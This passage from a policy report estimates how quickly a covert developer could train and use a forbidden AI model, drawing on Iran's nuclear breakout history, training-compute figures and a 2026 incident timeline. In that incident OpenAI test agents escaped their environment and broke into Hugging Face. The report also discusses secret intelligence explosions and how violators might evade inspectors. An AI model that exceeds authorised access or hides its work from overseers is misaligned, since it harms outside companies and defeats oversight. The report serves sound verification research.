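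The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but American intelligence agencies thought a secret plant more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls this a "sneak-out". To guard against it, the deal gave inspectors timely access to undeclared sites and let them monitor the centrifuge programme for 20 years. The one-year figure was temporary, because the limits on enrichment were due to start expiring in January 2026.

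### From a year to less than a week

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them one at a time, usually telling the inspectors beforehand.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | What Iran had |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months | Over 10,000 IR-1s running; about 200 kg of gas at 20 per cent |
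| Deal in force | About 12 months | 5,060 IR-1s enriching; up to 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred newer machines; 1,088 kg of uranium at 2–4.5 per cent |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Enrichment to 60 per cent, begun in April 2021 |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Enough uranium for more than a dozen bombs if enriched further |

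By 2021, returning to the deal would no longer have restored the full one-year breakout time. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and removed its centrifuges, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned from running more advanced ones. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* raised this concern, and State Department officials agreed that the restored breakout time would be under a year.

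Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the two countries argued Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That is enough for nine nuclear bombs at 48.6 kg each.

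The bombing also ended the inspections that had made the estimates possible. On 12 June Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the attack began that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

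A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and continued into the autumn. In November the IAEA's director general told its board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Outside analysts think that more than half of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is buried at Isfahan and the rest at Fordow and Natanz. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow opening.

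i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 December 2026 that the United States knew where the uranium was. The IAEA cannot confirm this, so other governments have to rely on his statement. American and Iranian officials both say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. No one outside Iran can calculate a reliable breakout time without knowing how many centrifuges still work and whether Iran can reach its stockpile. A hidden hall with 500 old IR-1 centrifuges, a tenth of the number the deal allowed, could further enrich 60 per cent uranium to make enough for one bomb in about seven weeks.

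### What the late discoveries were worth

Finding the plants years late was still useful because neither was finished. Governments had more than four years between the exposure of Natanz and the start of its main plant, and about two years for Fordow. They used the time for negotiations and sanctions, and the weapons programme stopped, but both plants still opened. Governments had this much time largely because construction was slow, and they would have had far less if a plant had been found a year after it opened. The record is also biased, since it contains only the sites that somebody found.

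Shrinking Iran's capacity also lengthened breakout time. While the deal was in force, breakout took about a year and inspectors could watch for it, so W was long and D was short. The bombing removed far more centrifuges than the deal had, and may have lengthened W further. But it also led to inspectors losing access, and D now has no obvious upper limit at sites they cannot enter. The deal's gains were lost quickly, as breakout time fell from about a year to about a week within three years of Iran's first breach in 2019.

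For more than three years after March 2022, Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb. It did not build one, and its enrichment plants did not come under major attack until June 2025. The short estimate therefore did not determine when anyone would act. If having material for one bomb had been the deadline, no response could have been in time. Other governments could wait because Iran still needed months to build the weapon itself, and because they saw no sign that it had decided to do so. The short estimate did matter in the end, since the attackers cited how close Iran was to a bomb.

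### Why a copied model is different

A country that loses a centrifuge hall to bombing, or dismantles it under inspection, has to build another before it can enrich uranium again. But a copied model may survive the loss of the data centre that produced it. Iran's uranium is a partial parallel because it is portable and probably survived two bombing campaigns, though Iran still needs working centrifuges to bring it to weapon grade.

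Governments also cannot count on the years of warning they had at Natanz, because a forbidden training run could begin in a data centre that is already working, with no unfinished plant to discover. Limits on capacity are a more useful precedent. With a quarter of the chips, the same run would take about four times as long, which could give a response time to take effect. The limits would have to be in place before training, because limits imposed afterwards would only slow the use of the model, and the developer would keep its methods, as Iran's engineers kept theirs.

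Governments might hesitate over a secret AI project as they did over Iran, but waiting would be riskier with AI. Iran still had to take several difficult steps before it could use its uranium as a weapon, and each gave outsiders another chance to notice, whereas a finished model is ready to use.

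## How long a frontier training run takes

A developer with a working data centre might take anywhere from a week to most of a year to finish a forbidden run, depending mainly on how many chips it uses. If the parties to an agreement want to stop the model from existing, the exploitation window, W, equals the length of the run, unless the agreement also forbids some of the preparation.

### The formula

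The length of a run follows from four numbers:

duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization).

Peak speed is how many operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is about 10^15. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into training. Chips lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another. Berg and Ho (2025) use the common assumption of 40 per cent in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* At 40 per cent, each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days.

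| Training compute | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 58 days |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because half a million chips spend more time waiting for each other and something is nearly always broken. Other errors make the estimates too long. Many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's new Rubin chips the speedup is a factor of 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. An inspector who assumed 16-bit training could therefore overestimate the length of a run by a factor of two to four. Utilization may also be rising slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field,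 found an increase of about 10% a year, though from only 22 models.

Outsiders can estimate the training compute if they know the model's size and how much text it was trained on. Pre-training, the first large run, takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

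### What past runs took

Meta released that model in July 2024 and published unusually full figures for its training. It used up to 16,384 H100s and 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to 78 days on the full cluster. In one 54-day stretch, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, almost eight a day.

The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model, released that December, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's. Both companies averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, which suggests the durations in the table are roughly 15 per cent too short for real runs of that period.

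OpenAI has never published such figures for GPT-4. Berg and Ho put its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A widely repeated outside estimate is that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days in 2022.

Less information is public for 2025 and 2026. The large developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The best available figures combine an outside estimate of the compute with a guess at the number of chips. Berg and Ho cite an estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. A run of that size would take 116 days on the 100,000 H100s that xAI first installed in its Colossus data centre, and less if xAI also used the chips it added later. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov guesses 25,000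 H100s and about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out at 87 days.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (trained 2022) | 2.1 × 10^25, estimated | About 25,000 A100s, estimated | 90–100, estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Up to 16,384 H100s | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s | 54 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4 × 10^26, estimated | 100,000 H100s, assumed | 116, calculated |
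| Claude Opus 4 series (2025–26) | 7.5 × 10^25, guessed | 25,000 H100s, guessed | 87, calculated |

The compute in this table varies by a factor of about 120, but the time only by a factor of about two. Developers seem to choose a run of two to four months and then gather enough chips to finish training in that time. Forecasters make the same assumption. Berg and Ho imagined an American national project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s and assumed a 100-day run. Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will need 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which 500,000 H100e would finish in 87 days.

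The three-month training run is therefore a commercial habit that a violator need not follow. A company with enough chips to train next year's model in 90 days could repeat a run a tenth of that size in nine days. If an agreement froze models at today's level but data centres kept adding chips, the shortest possible forbidden run would keep getting shorter.

### Reinforcement learning has no obvious end

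These durations cover entirely or mostly pre-training. A developer plans pre-training around a fixed amount of data and compute, and it stops when that runs out. Reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the model keeps improving and the developer keeps finding tasks for it.

In 2024 reinforcement learning could still be a small part of training. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours on all of V3's post-training, equal to two and a half hours on its cluster. By July 2025 xAI said it had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Extra chips also speed up reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because each round of learning has to wait for the model to attempt its tasks, and an attempt at a long programming job can take hours.

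Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in December that show how far a model can improve this way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he compared models' pre-training loss, which measures their error in predicting text, with their scores on an index of capability tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives the scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, scored 130, 133 and 140. Their losses were nearly identical, so most of that improvement probably came from work after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

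In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pre-trained models could become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. If so, a violator could skip the large pre-training run. It is also getting harder to tell when pre-training ends. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably resume pre-training on models they have already released.

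Months of reinforcement learning give inspectors more time to detect the run, but the violator can save a working copy of the model every day and use any that is good enough before training ends. If the parties fear one particular harmful use, W ends as soon as an intermediate version is capable of it, and both sides may be unable to predict that date.

### Why developers avoid very long runs

A developer with few chips could in principle make up for the shortage by training for two years. Developers don't do this because better chips and methods arrive during the run, and a rival who starts later can overtake the developer who started first.

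Epoch AI turned this argument into an estimate of the longest sensible run. The estimate assumes that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, while chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g each year. If the developer starts training T years before that date, it gets T years of computing on technology that is e^(−gT) times as good as what will be available at the end. The product, T × e^(−gT), is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that each year methods improve by a factor of 3 and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. This makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and T equal to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

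Actual runs have been approaching this limit. Among 38 of the largest language models since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want more compute have to use more chips.

The model is cruder than a figure like 8.6 months suggests. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared an earlier version of the model with the lengths of past runs. Nearly all its upper bounds held, but the data did not support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. The calculation is therefore better evidence that a two-year run would be wasteful than that anyone will plan for 8.6 months.

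If a government's hidden project cannot get newer chips, only its methods improve, and at Epoch AI's threefold rate the longest sensible run rises to 11 months. The argument also depends on the developer wanting the best model it can get. A violator who wants a particular capability might accept a slow run if that kept the site small.

### The same model needs less compute each year

Kaplan disclosed in the same essay that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, his co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models had used considerably less. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers compute perhaps the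 most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan also observed that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models before the disclosure, and afterwards cut his estimate to a quarter of that. An inspector who had relied on the earlier figure would have expected a run on a given cluster to last four times as long. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

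For a leading developer, 10^26 FLOP is now a small amount of computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per H100e, that would be enough to rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter. The whole fleet could do 10^26 FLOP in 30 hours, using about 1.4 per cent of the quarter's computing.

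Measuring how fast the compute requirement falls is hard because developers change their methods and their compute at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects. It combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability scale, then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family only the compute changes, so the differences show how much extra compute raises capability. Capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e. Among frontier models generally, capability rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. A developer without a year's improvement in methods would need about six times the compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to gain as much.

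At that rate a run that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs a sixth as much in a year and a thirty-sixth in two.

| Chips | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |

In the first column, a cluster of 1,000 chips would take too long to train a model that poses a threat, but in the last column it could do so in three months. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the run before most governments could meet to discuss it.

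Sixfold is the middle of a wide range. The three Llama families gave central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Small hidden runs may gain less than large ones, because many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs and pay off only at scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those factors multiply, the gain is 44-fold over six years, or just under twofold a year. But most of that gain came from data, and a violator can download a public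 dataset years before it breaks any promise.

Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not show that methods are improving seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer adds compute or data, and OpenAI measured loss only on its own code. Capability scores have also shown no acceleration of the same size.

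Whether the requirement would keep falling under an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits only training runs, researchers can still improve their methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these improvements would accumulate unused, so a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly, and thieves could pass the methods to others.

If training methods improve steadily, a violator can even finish sooner by delaying its start. With 10,000 chips, a developer that starts today needs 289 days to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year and the developer waits 71 days, the run takes 204 days and ends two weeks earlier. W is then 85 days shorter for the other parties, because waiting breaks no rule.

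### Preparation can take longer than the run

A violator without a suitable data centre has to build one. Berg and Ho report that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, although 16 months would usually be very impressive for a similar project. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Projects many times that size may have to wait for electricity, since power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build.

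Berg and Ho think a determined American government could avoid most of that wait by giving the project gas plants that companies already plan to build, or by requisitioning power from existing plants under emergency law. Those shortcuts would work better for an open national project than a secret one, because utilities, local officials and customers would notice them. The violator must also obtain the chips, and whether it could hide enough of them is a separate question.

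Developers then need to run experiments. They train a series of small models to forecast how a large one will perform, then do "derisking" runs, which test the new design at a larger scale. Many fail, and because each result affects the design of the next trial, extra chips can only partly shorten this stage. Berg and Ho suggest that such work is part of the reason GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort than OpenAI expected.

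A large rehearsal may be harder to pass off as lawful research than small experiments are. A developer preparing a run of 10^26 FLOP might first want a trial run of 10^25 FLOP, which an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 would permit. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. A training limit at that level would make the rehearsal a violation and could expose the project weeks before the main run.

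To illustrate the gain, suppose the experiments take one month, the run one month and post-training two months, and the other parties need two months to respond (L).

| The violation begins when the developer starts | Time until the model is usable (W) | Detection lag must be under |
|---|---|---|
| Building, at a very good pace (16 months) | 20 months | 18 months |
| Building, at xAI's pace (4 months) | 8 months | 6 months |
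| Experimenting | 4 months | 2 months |
| The final run | 3 months | 1 month |

A rule that covers only the run cannot let the parties stop it before it ends, because the run takes one month and the response takes two. Under a rule that also covers construction, they would have four months to detect even a builder as fast as xAI. Construction is also easier to notice than a forbidden run inside a busy data centre.

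This extra time exists only if the violator has to build something. A company that already runs several hundred thousand chips for its customers can reassign some of them in an afternoon, leaving only the experiments to do before the run. For such companies, the parties would have to rely on monitoring what the chips do or limiting how many any one site may hold.

Better training methods will also shorten construction, because a run will need fewer chips. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the run that now occupies 100,000 chips for 29 days would need about 2,800 to finish in the same time. They would draw roughly four megawatts, which an existing, ordinary commercial data centre could supply.

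## How soon a trained model can be used: Claude Mythos Preview and the July 2026 intrusion

A developer can start using a model before its training ends, so the other parties cannot infer from the length of a run when harm could begin. If they mainly fear harmful use, they also need to know how soon a developer can start using a new model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented recent example.

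### From first use to general release

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early signs of its abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a model back for 24 hours of tests before opening it to staff generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes about a dozen sets of checks that ran in parallel that day, while only a small group could use the model. Staff had started using earlier models as soon as a version looked ready.

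| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits access to about 50 organisations | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 105 |

Anthropic continued to evaluate the model during internal use. It later concluded that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model for real work. When Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026) in April, its staff had already spent a few weeks using the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many outside partners had also been using it for several weeks.

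The 105 days cover two models, because Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public and Fable 5 is a successor. About a week after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend access, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Anthropic withdrew the model and later restored it. A week is a short response time (L), but such an order only cuts off customers, and the developer still has the weights.

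OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, spent about six months testing and adjusting it, and released it in March 2023. The two intervals aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4's starts at the end of training and Mythos Preview's starts at first internal use. But in both cases the developer had a working model well before the public did, and outsiders could not have inferred from the release date when internal use began.

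If an agreement had banned internal use of a model like Mythos Preview, and the other parties had learned of a breach only from the developer's announcement, their detection lag, D, would have been 42 days. By then the developer would have known of thousands of flaws in other people's software.

### Delays that a covert developer can skip

Some of the delay before a model is used is technical. Besides post-training, the developer needs serving software, which splits the model across many chips and feeds it requests. A company that has run earlier models already has most of this software and could probably adapt it in days or weeks, unless the new model's design is very different.

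A developer also needs chips for inference, and may need a great many for a public release. Anthropic found demand for Fable 5 hard to predict, so it included the model in subscription plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would need to buy usage credits until there was enough capacity. A developer whose only users are its own staff needs far fewer chips.

The other delays are choices, and a covert developer can skip them. Anthropic spent several months on safeguards before it released a model of this class to the public. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that recognise dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards for rewards. Developers also set prices, build products and write documentation. Since August 2026 the White House has offered them a voluntary government review that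 can take up to 30 days before release, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

A violator might still run some safety tests for its own protection. Anthropic introduced its review partly to make sure that the model would not damage the company's internal systems, and a developer hiding its work has even more reason to avoid such an accident. But that review took only 24 hours, so the other parties should plan as if a prepared violator will start using a model as soon as some version of it works.

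### The chips that trained a model can run thousands of copies

When a training run ends, the violator has a large number of idle chips. It can use them to run many copies of the new model at once, each working on a different task.

Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training, because the developer no longer has to calculate how to adjust the weights. The compute that trained a model on D tokens could therefore produce up to 3D tokens of new output. If the run lasted T seconds and each copy writes r tokens a second, then

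number of copies = 3 × D × e ÷ (T × r),

where e is the chips' efficiency at inference as a fraction of their efficiency in training.

For example, one unconfirmed estimate is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips for about 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4* adds an equally unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion training tokens. A chip producing text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so e is assumed to be 0.1. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, those chips could run about 9,500 copies at once.

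Klu also estimates that serving GPT-4 takes a cluster of 128 chips. The 25,000 training chips would make 195 such clusters, and each would have to run about 49 copies at a time, which is plausible. The least certain number is e. There would be 28,500 copies if e were 0.3 and 2,850 if it were 0.03. Long documents also reduce the number of copies, because each copy then needs more memory. The calculation assumes that the violator switches every chip from training to inference.

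Copies of a model can work 168 hours a week, so 9,500 of them supply about as many working hours as 40,000 people on a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could not have done the work of 40,000 engineers in those hours, but newer models can do a growing share of that work.

A hidden cluster with a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long to train the model and could then run only 950 copies of it. The violator could run more by copying the weights to a declared data centre that already serves customers, where the extra inference might be hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

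### Harm during testing: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

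| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First unauthorised activity by agents, identified only afterwards |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of the activity, including forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents cause an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
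| 9 July | Agents get into another company's system |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI recognised what had happened 11 days after the agents first entered an outside system, and almost eight weeks after its staff first noticed something wrong. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of Hugging Face's announcement, but still did not suspect its own role, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

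Most of the lag came from failing to interpret the evidence. The managers who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Once OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, it found the connection in a day.

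Outside inspectors would have a harder job than OpenAI did. OpenAI could read all its own records and wanted to stop the attack, whereas a violator would restrict access and destroy evidence. Inspectors would have one advantage, because they would be looking for a breach from the beginning, while OpenAI's staff treated the early signs as routine faults. Even so, reaching a finding that rival governments accept would probably take at least as long as OpenAI took to understand its own agents.

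The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If an agreement restricted only internal use or release, testing this model might have been legal, and the harm would have come before any violation. Anthropic and Meta later found that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Parties who fear such accidents would therefore have to treat testing as use, or count the time available for detection from training. With such a model, even a response immediately after training might be too late.

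### What a violator can gain in days, months and years

The most immediate use of a new model may be finding and exploiting software flaws, because a violator needs only the model, some chips and a copy of the software. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws in a few weeks. By early June, the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

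Attackers can also learn about flaws by studying their fixes, because developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A software flaw is only useful to an attacker until someone repairs it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the companies that maintain important software so that they could find flaws before attackers did. A covert developer would keep its model to itself, and defenders would have to rely on weaker ones. If a violator can attack within days of getting a working model, and the other parties need two months to respond, detecting the model's internal use would be too late to prevent the first attack. The other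 parties would have to detect the training run, or reduce the damage beforehand by repairing software with the models they are allowed to use.

Speeding up AI research probably takes months to yield an advantage. Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that its overall research progress was less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still have to be tested on large numbers of chips. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

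These figures allow a rough estimate of the developer's advantage. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace of research, and the relation is a power law, a fourfold gain makes research about 1.3 times as fast. If the developer's research runs m times as fast as its rivals', t months of secret use add (m − 1) × t months to its lead. Six months of secret use would add less than two months at 1.3 times the rivals' pace, and six months at twice their pace. The estimate leaves out any further gain from a better successor and assumes that the rivals have no comparable model.

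Other evidence from the spring suggests modest gains. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and one thought so. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major discoveries that proved smaller on inspection. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written. Outside testers were more impressed. They gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, work that might take an experienced engineer up to a week. But they noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

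Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 similarly judged in June that the underlying model was still well below the company's engineers at AI research and that its abilities were on the expected trend. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these assessments, since a finding of dramatic acceleration would oblige it to take further precautions. It was also less confident in its April conclusion than in the equivalent one for any earlier model. Amodei later said that progress across the industry had sped up drastically since the summer, so both assessments may already be out of date.

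A military or economic advantage usually takes longer to gain because other people have to change how they work. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around them. AI could follow a similar course wherever it depends on physical tests, trained staff or new equipment. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast for its own specialists. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates, but any resulting drug would still need years of clinical trials.

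There are exceptions to slow adoption. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had finished in one day a change to Stripe's software that would have taken a team more than two months. A government can also order its agencies to adopt a model, and it doesn't need the whole economy to adopt it to break into a rival's networks. The argument that adoption is slow therefore applies better to economic strength than to espionage or sabotage.

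Secrecy also delays economic gains, because selling a forbidden model to thousands of companies would reveal the violation. A developer could instead use the model to improve its own products or to trade on financial markets, but both would bring in less than selling the model openly, and unexplained success might attract attention.

### Could a developer keep rapid AI research secret?

A developer that used a forbidden model only to improve its successor would avoid most of these problems because it would need no customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers whether a company could do this through an intelligence explosion, which it defines as a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people in every important field. The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry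 about.

A company might want secrecy to keep its rivals from racing harder or stealing the model, or because it fears that its own government would shut it down or take it over. A government might also demand secrecy if it regarded the work as a military asset.

The essay's strongest argument is that AI could let a company run a large secret project with fewer people who might leak it. Such projects normally employ hundreds. If AI systems do most of the research, a small group of senior scientists could direct thousands of AI copies. The copies can't talk to friends outside the company, and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch the remaining employees and restrict what each team knows.

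Money is a harder problem, because investors want to see products and revenue. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion and suggests that a company could pay for it by selling weaker models. Those sales would also explain why its data centres were busy.

However, a company that stops offering its best model to customers loses what it learns from them, which may be important for training. Foreign intelligence services would try to find out what it was doing, and large data centres are easy to see. One commenter on the essay argued that competition would greatly reduce the value of each further gain in intelligence, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. If that is right, a company has less to gain from a secret project. The commenter also thought the evidence so far pointed against secrecy.

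Employees might also raise the alarm. The author at first doubted that the public would believe them, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Another commenter replied that an employee could bring proof, such as records of the model doing research on its own or extensive internal correspondence. The author accepted that this made a credible warning more likely. An agreement could help further by protecting such employees and naming an office that must examine their evidence.

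Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it did not plan to sell it generally, and it published the model's weaknesses in detail. Dozens of outside organisations also knew about the model. But although Anthropic was not trying to hide the model, its staff had been using it for six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI disclosed its internal research model only after that model had attacked another company.

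Outsiders may also find it harder to judge how useful the newest models are for AI research. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about developing frontier language models and redirect them to a weaker model. Anthropic added them to avoid helping less careful developers, but they also prevent customers from fully testing the public version on the work that would make a secret project dangerous. Inspectors would need access to the company's unrestricted internal model and records of how much of the company's research it was doing.

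## Monitoring declared chips: random inspection, compute reports and agreed delays

Declared chips are chips whose existence and location the owner has reported to the other parties. Counting them doesn't show what they computed, so inspectors need records of the work and a way to check those records without reading all of them. The detection lag, D, depends on how many chips the inspectors check, how often they check, and how long the parties argue over an odd result.

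### Snapshots, transcripts and samples

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out an early and detailed monitoring design. The first record comes from each chip's firmware, or built-in control software, which occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. In a large run each chip may hold only a piece of the model, but a piece is enough to connect the chip to the run.

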